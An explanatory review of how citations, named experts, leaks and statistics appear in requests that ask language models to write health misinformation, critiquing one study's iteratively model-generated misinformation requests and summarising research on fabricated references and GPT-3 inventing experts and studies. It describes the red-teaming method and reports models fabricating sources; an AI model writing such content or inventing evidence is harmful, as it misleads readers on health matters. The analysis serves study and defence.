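# Citations, Primary Sources and Expert Authority in Requests for AI-Written Misinformation

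## What credibility-signalling language is and why it can mislead

Credibility-signalling language is wording that gives readers a reason to trust a claim but doesn't prove it, such as a footnote, a professor's name or a percentage with a decimal point. Honest writers use it constantly because it tells readers where a claim came from. It also appears in messages that ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write or defend false claims, and in the models' replies.

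### Basic terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The same paragraph can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and only misinformation when a believer passes it on. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, also distinguish the two by intent, and add that a claim must be judged false on the best evidence of its time. They separate claims that evidence has shown to be false from unconfirmed claims and honest disagreement between experts. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, uses the term more broadly, counting health claims "unsupported by evidence" as misinformation too. The narrower usage suits the study of requests better, since a person can ask for an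 article on an open question without asking for a falsehood.

A misinformation request is a message asking a language model to write, support or confirm a false claim. The sender may be a propagandist, a researcher testing the model or a worried parent who believes the claim. Synthetic misinformation is misinformation that a language model wrote. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Calling a reference fabricated does not imply that the model intended to deceive, but a person who knowingly presents one as real evidence may be spreading disinformation.

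### Types of credibility signal

A credibility signal is a feature of a text that readers take as a sign they can trust it. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any small unit of information used as evidence in judging credibility, including signs of low quality such as spelling mistakes. Some signals are in the text itself and others are in its context, such as the website's reputation. There is no agreed list, but a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, collected more than 200.

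Misinformation requests can involve only credibility signals that a writer can put into words, and most of these fall into five types. The table illustrates each type with the invented claim that tomatoes ripen faster beside a ticking clock. The people, journal and institute are also invented.

| Type of signal | Example | What a reader would have to do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation or journal | Harrow and Pell reported the clock effect in the Journal of Kitchen Botany in 2019. | Find the article and read it |
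| Primary source or leaked document | A leaked memo from a seed company describes its secret clock trials. | Obtain the memo and establish who wrote it |
| Named expert or institution | Dr Ilse Harrow of the Ripening Institute keeps a clock in her greenhouse. | Confirm that she exists, holds the post and said so |
| Statistic | Tomatoes beside a clock ripened 23.4 per cent sooner. | Trace the figure to its data |
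| Admission of uncertainty | Nobody has yet tested cherry tomatoes. | Ask whether the main claim has any support at all |

A primary source is the original record of a finding or event, such as a study, document or testimony. A leaked document purports to be such a record, rather than only pointing to one as a citation does. Leaks also suit false claims because their secrecy offers a ready explanation for why the reader cannot find them anywhere else.

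A named expert may be real or made up. Baydili and colleagues distinguish impersonating a real clinician, which uses that person's existing standing, from inventing a clinician and their standing entirely. They call the resulting appearance of credibility "synthetic authority".

Precision makes statistics persuasive, but a model can produce precise figures without any data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for the earth sciences, describes an answer that put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's training, not from the data the agent had received, and it looked exactly like the numbers in the answer that did come from data.

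Admitting uncertainty can make a writer look fair. There is less evidence on this, and the closest comes from research on correcting misinformation. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 543 participants believed two-sided corrections more than one-sided ones. An admission misleads when it concerns only a detail and leaves the central falsehood in place, as the line about cherry tomatoes does.

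### Asserted and requested evidence

A misinformation request can contain two kinds of credibility signal. Asserted evidence is evidence the sender presents as already existing, such as a study or an official report. Requested evidence is evidence the sender asks the model to supply, such as citations or expert statements. For example, a gardener might tell a model that a Dutch greenhouse trial settled the clock question in 2021, then ask for a newsletter article with three journal references and a comment from an agronomist. The trial is asserted evidence, while the references and the comment are requested evidence.

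The model faces a different task in each case. The Dutch trial is a premise, which the model can accept, question or ignore. If the model accepts it, the falsehood came from the gardener and the model has only improved the wording. The model has to supply the three references itself, and if no such papers exist, it can either admit that or invent them. One reply can fail at the first task and succeed at the second, for instance by repeating the trial as fact but declining to invent references. A test that scores whole replies as refusals or successes would not capture this difference.

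Some wording both asserts that evidence exists and asks for it, as in a request for "the studies that prove it." The asserted evidence can also be real. A person may name a genuine study but misstate its result, and a search for the title would then confirm that the study exists without exposing the error. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) lists authority-based claims among the themes of constructed misinformation requests.

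Asking for references appears to make a large difference to whether a model cites sources. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions on the same topics to ten models with and without a request for references. The 3,030 replies given without that request contained no formal citations. Naser concludes that asking for references triggers fabrication. However, the detector was strict, counting a citation only if it found at least two of three elements: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) or volume and page numbers. It could have missed loose mentions such as "a Harvard study", which also signal credibility.

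### Why readers rely on signals

To check a reference properly, a reader has to find the article, perhaps pay for it, understand it, and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Hardly anyone does this for every claim, so readers take the presence of a reference as support without checking what it says. This is reasonable as long as most writers cite honestly.

A Macmillan textbook defines source credibility as a combination of expertise and trustworthiness. A professor's title signals expertise, while an admission of uncertainty mainly signals trustworthiness. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles, including one about antihistamine drugs, attributed to more or less trustworthy sources. Readers at first discounted the material from untrustworthy sources, but four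 weeks later the source no longer made a difference, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*.

The delayed gain in influence became known as the sleeper effect, though later research cast doubt on its strength and reliability. *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, credits a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín with showing that it does occur reliably under certain conditions, for example when people think hard about a message when they receive it. *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*, from the University of Illinois, describes research that found a sleeper effect for credible sources too, in which a weak argument can gain influence over time if a credible source delivered it. If these results carry over to synthetic misinformation, a false claim could still influence readers after they forget where it came from.

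According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people judge a message by its arguments when they have the motivation and ability to think about it. Otherwise they rely on cues that need little thought, such as the speaker's credentials. A botanist reading about the clock would ask how sound could affect a tomato, while a hurried gardener might accept the claim because of Dr Harrow's title and three references. Authority bias is the tendency to accept a claim because of who supposedly supports it, whatever the evidence, and the model predicts more of it when readers are tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject. In a survey of 487 adults that Baydili and colleagues review, respondents who reported a higher mental load had weaker intentions to verify health advice from AI and were more inclined to follow it unchecked.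 This fits the prediction, but the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that mental load caused the difference.

It is less clear how much weight each signal carries. Srba and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found news articles with explicit citations more credible. They also review a comparison of 28 signals in which links, publisher and author contributed most to people's judgements. But a study of online health information found that content mattered in 57.3% of cases and source or context in only 26.0%. Work on Chinese social media found that credentials had a limited effect, so an expert's name does not carry the same weight everywhere.

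### How a model writes a reference without looking anything up

Judging a text by its signals of credibility serves readers well only while those signals are hard to fake. Inventing a convincing paper used to require some knowledge of a field's authors, journals and jargon, but a language model can now supply that knowledge from its training text.

A language model writes by predicting likely words, and as Nan points out, this process does not verify facts. References are unusually predictable because surname, year, title, journal and page numbers follow a fixed order, so a model can reproduce the pattern for any topic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish patterns that a model can learn from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it can only memorise. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis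 implies that the model, before any further training, will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A reference's list of co-authors is similarly arbitrary. Consistent with this, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that author names were wrong far more often than any other part of the reference, while switching between eight citation styles had no measurable effect on errors.

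Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general bound. Roughly, such a model writes errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. The bound holds when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The question of who wrote an obscure paper has practically endless wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to guess instead of answering "I don't know" to the way developers grade them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a more specific fault inside one of the company's models. A circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, and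 a competing signal switches that circuit off when the model recognises a familiar name. Sometimes the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The circuit still switches off, and the model produces a plausible answer. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so invented answers may have many other causes.

Language models do not always invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fabrication rates from 10% to 98% for models tested without web search, but two of the models often declined to give a reference at all. The paper also describes bad references that contain real details. One model gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to an orthodontics paper. More commonly, a model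 named a real paper and its true first author but made up the co-authors.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that give wrong details for real papers. *MuninAI* (2026) highlights another check, which is whether an existing source supports the claim. A reader who follows a link to a real article has confirmed only that the article exists.

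Access to a search engine doesn't ensure that a model cites only sources it found. In one literature-review session that *From FAIR to AWARE* describes, 7 of the 21 DOIs that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. Training with search tools may even have increased fabrication in models that lack them. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from three Chinese families and finds that the 2026 releases cite far more than those of 2025, which exposes users to more fabricated references per answer. It conjectures that the newer models learned to cite while they had search tools and continue to do so without them. If that is right, Naser's finding that models cite only on request may not hold for long.

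### Three separate questions

Researchers study three questions about credibility signals: what misinformation requests contain, what models write in reply, and what readers believe afterwards. To study requests, they compare the wording. To study replies, they compare the models' texts or run safeguard audits, which put a fixed set of harmful requests to a model and score whether it refuses. To study beliefs, they need experiments on readers, who may be people or other language models. Observations of real use can help answer any of these questions, but researchers usually have less control over the causes.

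Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Baydili and colleagues therefore distinguish between the production of false content, its spread, its perceived credibility, changes in behaviour and clinical harm. If most requests about clocks and tomatoes mentioned the Dutch trial, that would show how senders write, but a researcher would have to send the same request with and without the trial to learn whether mentioning it changes the reply. If the model invented more references when the trial was mentioned, researchers would still need to show both articles to gardeners and ask what they believed after reading them. Whether the gardeners then bought a clock would be a separate question about behaviour.

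## Comparing misinformation requests with ordinary health questions

Hussain and colleagues compared the wording of 96 misinformation requests with that of 96 messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Terms such as "citations", "primary sources" and "verify" stood out in the misinformation requests. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to make false claims look credible and advise developers to watch for such language when filtering requests. However, all the misinformation requests were written by a language model that had been instructed to seek evidence for the claims. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people ask for misinformation, and a filter based on these words could flag far more honest users than dishonest ones.

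### Where the two sets of messages came from

The researchers used the fact-checking sites FactCheck.org and Snopes to choose three false health claims. The claims were that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, a viral disease; that colloidal silver, a liquid containing tiny silver particles, is safe for babies and for pregnant or breastfeeding women; and that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax.

They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, write batches of ten requests intended to make a language model support these claims. The researchers tried each batch on GPT-3.5 in a separate session, showed the failures to the model that had written them and asked for a new batch. They continued until over 100 requests had produced misinformation. The final collection has 109 requests, with 37 about mpox, 36 about colloidal silver and 36 about the supposed hoax.

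The ordinary messages came from WildChat, a log of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators collected the chats by giving people free access to the chatbot. A keyword search of the log found 2,228 messages for COVID-19, 145 for colloidal silver and 34 for mpox. The researchers removed two very long mpox messages that contained text in other languages, then took all 32 remaining mpox messages and 32 on each of the other two topics. They also drew 32 misinformation requests on each claim, giving 96 ordinary messages and 96 misinformation requests.

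The WildChat messages fit the label "ordinary health questions" only loosely. The only keyword for the pandemic was "covid-19", so the search would pick up any message that mentioned the disease in passing. The keywords for colloidal silver included "alternative medicine", and those for mpox included "zoonotic disease", meaning any disease that passes from animals to people. The phrases that the researchers extracted from these messages include "gen Z", "music preferences", "supply chains" and "jumper's knee". A question about Generation Z's music preferences during the pandemic has little in common with a question about whether a vaccine causes mpox, so some of the difference in wording must come from the difference in subject.

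The ordinary messages in the comparison were also unusually long. In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 3,000 English conversations from WildChat, excluding mathematics and coding, and found that user messages averaged 95.7 words. The ordinary messages in the comparison averaged more than four times that, if the published lengths are in characters, as seems likely. A keyword search is more likely to pick up long messages because a pasted essay has more chances than a short question to contain the keyword. Joko and colleagues also found that users were looking for information in only a third of their messages. In many of the rest, they asked for creative writing or editing.

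### What the requests contained

Hussain and colleagues sorted the 109 requests using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They named the groups by hand and then placed each request in one of nine categories.

| What the requests in the category rely on | Requests |
|---|---|
| An imagined world or an assumed identity | 32 |
| Experts and peer-reviewed studies | 16 |
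| Leaks, whistleblowers and secret research | 15 |
| Suppressed knowledge or forgotten history | 12 |
| Reported effects of a disease or treatment | 10 |
| Disputes about scientific evidence | 8 |
| Health emergencies | 6 |
| Conspiracies and hidden political aims | 5 |
| Official reports that supposedly expose a deception | 5 |

Four of the categories centre on studies, experts or documents, and together they hold 44 requests, 40% of the total. The true share of requests that mention evidence is probably much higher, because the researchers put a request that fitted several categories only in whichever came first in their order. A request that imagined another world and also asked for journal articles would count in only one category. The paper prints one example from each of the nine categories. All nine mention a study, a report, an official or some other evidence, and five ask outright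 for citations or sources.

In general, models obeyed requests that relied on supposed leaks more often than requests that relied on emergencies.

The researchers also used standard language software to pick out the noun phrases, verbs and word pairs typical of each set. The table gives a selection.

| | Misinformation requests | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | citations, references, primary sources, medical experts, health organization reports, this claim | social media, gen Z, music preferences, bee pollen |
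| Verbs | agree, confirm, prove, support, verify, imagine | have, use, include, make, help, find, provide |
| Word pairs | please provide, sources including, primary sources, safe effective, help craft | media platforms, supply chains, wet markets |

"Citations" and "references" look mostly like requested evidence. "Medical experts" and "health organization reports" could be either asserted or requested, and a list of phrases doesn't show which. Some entries have more to do with the claims than with credibility. "Safe effective", for example, probably comes from requests about colloidal silver, where the claim is that it is safe.

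The two columns also overlap. "Provide" and "help" are typical verbs in the ordinary messages, but "please provide" and "help craft" are typical word pairs in the misinformation requests. Hussain and colleagues don't report how often any of these words appeared, so readers can't tell whether "citations" was twice or fifty times as common in the misinformation requests.

They do give averages for four other features.

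| Average per message | Misinformation requests | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 938 | 2,556 |
| Punctuation marks | 10 | 87 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Dale–Chall readability score | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is presumably characters, since an average of 938 words is hardly possible when none of the nine printed examples reaches 100. The average misinformation request would then be about 155 words long and the average ordinary message about 425.

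The researchers suggest that the high share of distinct words in the misinformation requests may reflect "more academic language". The Dale–Chall readability formula combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones, and a higher score means harder text. Academic language would normally raise the score, but the misinformation requests scored slightly lower. This difference (p = 0.045) could easily be due to chance, given that the researchers tested several features.

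The largest difference is in punctuation. The ordinary messages had about 34 punctuation marks per 1,000 characters and the misinformation requests about 11. Because these are rates, message length does not explain the difference. Lists, links and pasted documents might, since people often paste such material into a chatbot. If so, punctuation would distinguish messages written by people from those written by GPT-3.5 more than honest requests from dishonest ones.

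### Whether the wording shows an attempt to gain credibility

Hussain and colleagues write that the noun phrases "suggest an attempt to enhance credibility". But GPT-3.5 chose these words, and the researchers' instructions explain many of them. The interpretation would be natural if people had chosen the words, since a person who wants to spread a false claim and asks for three journal references presumably wants readers to trust the result.

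The researchers told GPT-3.5 to concentrate on a few approaches, including getting other models to generate evidence for the claims. They also asked for imaginary scenarios. During the session, they reminded it to write requests that would make a model verify the claims and agree with them. "Verify", "agree" and "imagine" then appeared among the typical verbs. The instructions also included a sample claim about the pandemic that mentioned a report and an admission by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-3.5 may have written about reports and citations because it was following its instructions. To find out, the researchers could have repeated the exercise without mentioning evidence and counted how often "citations" still appeared.

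Another problem is that the researchers kept only the requests that worked. Suppose GPT-3.5 drafted 100 requests and 50 of them mentioned a study. If 60% of those succeeded, compared with 30% of the others, the researchers would keep 30 requests that mention a study and 15 that don't. Two-thirds of the collection would then mention a study, although only half of the drafts did. The collection could also underrepresent such requests, if mentioning a study made models more likely to refuse. Keeping only successes makes sense for testing models against working requests, but it makes the collection a poor guide to what senders typically write, since many of their requests presumably fail.

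The researchers also filtered the ordinary messages, keeping only those that WildChat's labels marked as free of toxicity, to focus on genuine health questions and leave out misinformation requests. If the filter removed angry messages demanding that ChatGPT admit the pandemic was a hoax, it also removed messages from some of the ordinary users most likely to write "admit", "prove" or "confirm". That would exaggerate the difference between the two sets. Misinformation requests can also be polite, so some may have stayed among the ordinary messages.

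Finally, GPT-3.5 wrote all 109 requests, so they are more like 109 samples from one writer than samples from 109 writers. Their average length is almost the same for all three claims, at 925, 940 and 950, which suggests that the model was following a pattern. The paper's statistical tests, however, treat each request as an independent observation. The p-value for the difference in vocabulary is about 3 in a billion billion, which makes it implausible that the gap between these two sets of text is due to chance. We can't infer from this whether another model, or a person, would write the same way. GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out in 2025, and newer models may write differently.

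Hussain and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2023) for the idea that misinformation requests use credibility-enhancing language. That study examined misinformation written by a model rather than the requests for it, so it offers less support for the idea than it seems to.

The interpretation may still be right, since people who want convincing misinformation have an obvious reason to ask for references. But a fair test would need requests from many writers, including requests that failed, and a closer comparison group, ideally people who ask about the same three claims because they want to know whether they are true. A worried mother who has read that colloidal silver is safe for babies might well ask a chatbot to confirm it and to name the medical experts who say so. If her message contains the same words as the misinformation requests, those words cannot be used to determine the sender's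 purpose. Hussain and colleagues call their comparison exploratory and acknowledge that the samples are small and cover only three claims.

### Vocabulary and text length

The share of distinct words, which linguists call the type-token ratio, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The clock ticks and the tomato ripens" has seven words, six of them different, so its share is 0.86. As a text gets longer, the writer has to reuse words like "the" and "and", so the share falls. Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* calls this sensitivity to length well established and notes that researchers have been trying to correct for it for more than a century.

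The ordinary messages were 2.7 times as long as the misinformation requests, so they would have a lower share of distinct words even if both groups had equally rich vocabularies. Heaps' law gives a way to estimate how much lower. According to this law, the number of distinct words in a text grows roughly as its length raised to some power below 1. If that power is *b*, the share of distinct words is proportional to length raised to the power *b* − 1, as *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) shows for large collections of text. For two sets of texts that differ only in length, this gives:

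share in the longer texts = share in the shorter texts × (shorter length ÷ longer length)^(1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.77, the expected share for the ordinary messages is 0.81 × (938 ÷ 2,556)^0.23, or 0.64. Hussain and colleagues found the same share, so length alone could account for the whole gap. The calculation uses only the ratio of the two lengths, so it makes little difference whether they are measured in characters or words.

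The answer depends on the exponent, and published values vary widely. Stanford NLP's online textbook gives 0.49 for a collection of more than 100,000 words. Fontanelli and Li (2025), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, studied 20 books and found that in most of them the exponent falls as the text gets longer, which explains why such values don't suit short messages. When they divided *War and Peace* into sections, most of them short, and fitted a single exponent, they got 0.756. They also fitted a curve to each book that lets the exponent change with length. The median curve implies an exponent of about 0.80 between 155 and 425 words. At the high end, *Proper Interpretation of Heaps' and Zipf's Laws* (2023) reports 0.91 for a list of 20 article titles. The titles in such a list are largely unrelated, so words repeat less than in a connected message.

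| Text behind the exponent | Exponent | Expected share for the ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of over 100,000 words (Stanford NLP) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| *War and Peace*, mostly short sections (Fontanelli and Li) | 0.756 | 0.63 |
| Value assumed above | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Median of 20 books at 155 to 425 words (Fontanelli and Li) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| List of 20 article titles (*Proper Interpretation*) | 0.91 | 0.74 |

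An exponent of 0.77 is therefore reasonable for texts of this size, though slightly low. With an exponent of 0.80, length would explain 0.15 of the 0.17 gap. For individual books, the same method gives about 0.71 for John Locke's *Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* and 0.84 for *Beowulf*, which would put the ordinary messages at 0.61 and 0.69 respectively.

Books differ from chat messages, and one side of this comparison was machine-written. Studies of machine-written text disagree on which way that would shift the result. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) found that text from a family of older models gained new words unusually fast, though less so in the larger models. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found a lower share of distinct words in model-written text than in human writing.

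There is also reason to think that length explains less than the whole gap. The calculation treats every ordinary message as average in length, but real messages vary a lot, and very short ones have very high shares. For example, if half the messages had 100 words and half had 750, the average length would still be 425 words. With an exponent of 0.77, the expected average share would be 0.73, and length would explain only about half of the gap.

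The other reason is that the results for the separate topics don't match what the simple calculation predicts. The ordinary messages about COVID-19 had an average length of 3,766 and those about mpox only 1,311. If length alone mattered, their shares of distinct words should be about 0.59 and 0.75. Yet Hussain and colleagues report that the averages for each topic were close to the overall ones, though they don't give the figures, so it is hard to know how close.

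Length probably explains at least half of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it. It would also help explain why, as Hussain and colleagues note, their result contradicts a 2023 study of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. In that study, the jailbreak prompts had less varied vocabulary than ordinary prompts, but they were also longer, whereas the misinformation requests were shorter than ordinary health questions. In both studies, the longer texts had the lower share of distinct words.

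A better method is to compare texts at the same length. One measure, HD-D, calculates the expected share of distinct words in a random sample of fixed size, usually 42 words, from each text. Another, the moving average, takes the share in every run of 50 consecutive words and averages the results. In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen prefers HD-D for judging a whole text, because the moving average gives less weight to words near the beginning and end. In an artificial text of 200 words, shifting 48 rare words from the edge to the middle almost doubled the moving average, from 0.176 to 0.338, but did not change HD-D. This could matter for short requests, where the sender often asks for evidence in the last sentence.

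Researchers disagree about whether any measure completely removes the effect of length. *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* cites a study of 38 language learners in which none of the measures tested was fully independent of length in samples of 50 to 200 words. Bestgen argues that such studies use a flawed method, because cutting a text into pieces also separates repeated words. Either measure would still be much fairer than the raw share. Hussain and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison.

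### Filtering requests by their wording

Hussain and colleagues conclude that their word analysis revealed "strong signals for filtering", namely varied vocabulary, nouns used to seek credibility and verbs used to seek validation. They suggest filters that look for validation-seeking language combined with alternate identities or realities. Such filters would flag fewer innocent messages than filters that look for single words. The researchers also want models to check their own replies.

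However, they did not test a filter of this kind. They did train classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, and some were about 99% accurate. But they trained them on models' answers and Reddit posts, never on the requests. Recognising a false article about colloidal silver is a different task from recognising a request for one, so the 99% figure cannot be used to predict how well a request filter would work.

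Varied vocabulary would be an especially poor signal. Short texts have a high share of distinct words, so a filter based on that share would mostly flag short messages. The average WildChat message in Joko and colleagues' sample had about 96 words. With an exponent of 0.77, a message of that length would have a share of about 0.9 if its vocabulary were no richer than that of the misinformation requests, which scored 0.81. The filter would then rank the typical chat message as more suspicious than the misinformation requests.

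The nouns and verbs have a different weakness in that many honest people use them. History teachers require students to work from primary sources, so students ask chatbots where to find them. Journalists and fact-checkers ask models to verify claims. Wikipedia editors need references, and doctors and researchers reviewing the evidence on a treatment need the original studies. A patient may ask which medical experts support a treatment before paying for it. Public advice about chatbots also tells people to ask for sources and check them, so a filter that penalised these words would penalise people who follow that advice.

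Two gardeners have heard that tomatoes ripen faster beside a ticking clock. One asks for primary sources because she doubts the claim and wants to see whether any exist. The other wants primary sources to cite in a newsletter that promotes the claim, and doesn't mind if the model invents them. Both messages contain the phrase "primary sources", but the gardeners want to do different things with the answer, and possibly only the second gardener knows that.

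If misinformation requests were rare, even a filter that made few mistakes would mostly flag other requests. Suppose that a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of which seek misinformation, and that a filter catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 misinformation requests and 9,999 others. These figures are invented, and a filter based on vocabulary would probably be less accurate.

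| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests that seek misinformation | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter flags 10,089 requests, of which 90 (0.9%) seek misinformation. If the chatbot refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 honest users for each user seeking misinformation.

Catching more of the misinformation requests would hardly help. If a filter caught all 100 but still wrongly flagged 1% of honest requests, just under 1% of its flags would be right, because there are so many more honest requests. For half of its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest request in 11,000.

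A test with equal numbers of both kinds of message hides this problem. Given 96 misinformation requests and 96 ordinary messages, the same filter would flag about 86 of the misinformation requests and one ordinary message, so 99% of its flags would be right. That percentage is so high because misinformation requests are much more common in the test than in normal traffic. To know how a filter will perform, developers therefore need to count its false alarms on a large sample of normal traffic.

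The result depends heavily on what share of requests seek misinformation. If the share were a little over 1% instead of 0.01%, about half of the flags would be right. What happens after a flag also matters. Refusing the request harms honest users, whereas sending it to a slower, more careful check inconveniences them very little. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 10,089 flagged requests, it would flag 81 that seek misinformation and about 100 that don't, so 45% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would probably not be independent. For example, if both checks reacted to the phrase "primary sources", they would wrongly flag the same history students.

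A second check would therefore have to use different information, such as the sender's apparent intent or the rest of the conversation. It could consider whether the sender treats the claim as an open question, wants the text for publication, and asks for real or made-up references. This would separate the two gardeners if the second one mentioned the newsletter, but not if she left it out, and a dishonest sender can also invent an innocent purpose. To test such a classifier, researchers would need honest requests that contain the same vocabulary as the misinformation requests. Otherwise a classifier that only counted the word "citations" could score as well as one that recognised intent.

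Filters on requests also miss falsehoods that nobody asked for. Joko and colleagues conservatively estimated that 18% to 51% of the WildChat conversations contained claims worth checking, depending on the method. Many of these claims appeared when people wanted help with creative writing or editing and had not asked for facts. In one case, a user asked for a mock lawsuit over a punch in a park in Ontario, and ChatGPT based it on a law that does not exist. The request contained none of the words on Hussain and colleagues' lists, so a vocabulary filter would have let it through. Looking up the law would have exposed the error, whatever the user intended.

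## Comparing AI-written misinformation with human-written misinformation

A language model can add sources, experts and statistics to a false claim without being asked. The best-known early evidence is *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared human-written false stories about COVID-19 with versions of the same stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came out before ChatGPT. GPT-3 described its sources' credentials twice as often as the human writers did. Almost all of the difference was in news items rather than social media posts. The human "news items" were often not real articles, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks.

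### How the researchers paired the texts

Zhou and colleagues started with 12,408 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation from three existing datasets. They assumed that humans had written it, because most of it was collected before June 2020 and the rest by December 2020, when few people had access to a capable language model. They used a topic model to sort the collection into five themes and took the 50 most typical items from each. The resulting 250 items included 97 news stories and 153 social media posts.

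The researchers then reduced each item to its story, type, purpose and evidence, leaving out modifiers and minor details. The story is the bare claim, the type is news or post, and the purpose is to report, instruct or comment. They used these elements to write two prompts per item, one for a news version and one for a post, and gave all 500 prompts to GPT-3. Its texts averaged 119 tokens, or about 90 words.

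In 112 of the 250 items, the human writer had mentioned some kind of evidence, such as a photo, a memo or a research study. The prompts for those items named the same kind of evidence, so when GPT-3 cited a study, it may only have been following the prompt. The other 138 prompts named no evidence, and GPT-3 had to come up with any it used. Zhou and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, so it is unclear how much evidence GPT-3 added on its own. But if it had only followed the prompts, its texts would have cited evidence about as often as the human originals.

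In one example from the paper, a human writer claimed, without citing anything, that sunshine and hot drinks neutralise the virus. In its news version, GPT-3 added a source, attributing the claim to a study at the University of Southampton. In its post version, it mentioned no study and wrote that "some people believe" the claim.

### News items and posts

Zhou and colleagues coded 120 of the pairs, 60 of news items and 60 of posts, for features that journalists advise readers to look for. Overall, 28.33% of the GPT-3 texts established a source's credibility, for example by naming a researcher's university, compared with 14.17% of the human-written texts. But the results for news items and posts were very different.

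| Feature of the text | News, human | News, GPT-3 | Posts, human | Posts, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 40.00% | 56.67% | 31.67% | 30.00% |
| Establishes the source's credibility | 11.67% | 38.33% | 16.67% | 18.33% |
| Statements by experts, studies or official bodies | 6.67% | 31.67% | 18.33% | 20.00% |
| Statistics | 1.67% | 15.00% | 8.33% | 13.33% |
| Photos, videos or documents | 41.67% | 36.67% | 13.33% | 11.67% |
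| Personal experience or opinion | 5.00% | 10.00% | 16.67% | 25.00% |
| Alternatives or uncertainties | 1.67% | 23.33% | 0.00% | 15.00% |
| Assertive wording, such as "must" | 10.00% | 21.67% | 11.67% | 41.67% |

Seventeen human texts and 34 GPT-3 texts established a source's credibility, and news items account for 16 of the 17 additional texts. News items also account for 15 of the 16 additional texts with what the researchers call testimonial evidence, meaning statements by experts, studies or official bodies. The increase in the use of statistics was also statistically significant only for news.

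The researchers read all 500 of GPT-3's texts and found that 339 (68%) added details, often including people's full names and affiliations. They did not count named experts separately. In one case, a human writer had attributed a claim about inhaling steam to unnamed doctors. GPT-3 attributed it to a named infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and added a quotation from a supposed interview with Fox News.

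Alternatives or uncertainties were mentioned in 23 GPT-3 texts but only one human text, with an increase in both genres. One GPT-3 text, for example, described its advice as just one of many ways to avoid the coronavirus. The researchers also read all 500 texts and found that 66 (13%) admitted uncertainty or limitations, for example by saying that more research was needed. Yet GPT-3 was more assertive than the human writers, especially in posts. These findings are compatible because a writer can admit that a detail is unknown and still tell readers what they must do.

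Some of these passages were not misleading. Zhou and colleagues' example of acknowledging another viewpoint is a text about the Grenon family, who promoted drinking bleach as a cure. GPT-3 wrote that the family might believe in their product but advised readers to speak to a doctor before trying it. This advice is sound and goes against the claim in the prompt. The researchers say that GPT-3 rarely questioned a claim, but only 23 texts mentioned alternatives or uncertainties, so even a few such cases would matter.

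### Why genre matters

News articles usually name their sources, quote officials and give figures. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of news, so it probably followed these conventions when prompted for a news item, whether or not the story was true. Posts have no such conventions, and GPT-3's posts established a source's credibility about as often as human-written posts did. GPT-3's use of sources therefore seems to depend more on the genre than on whether the content is false.

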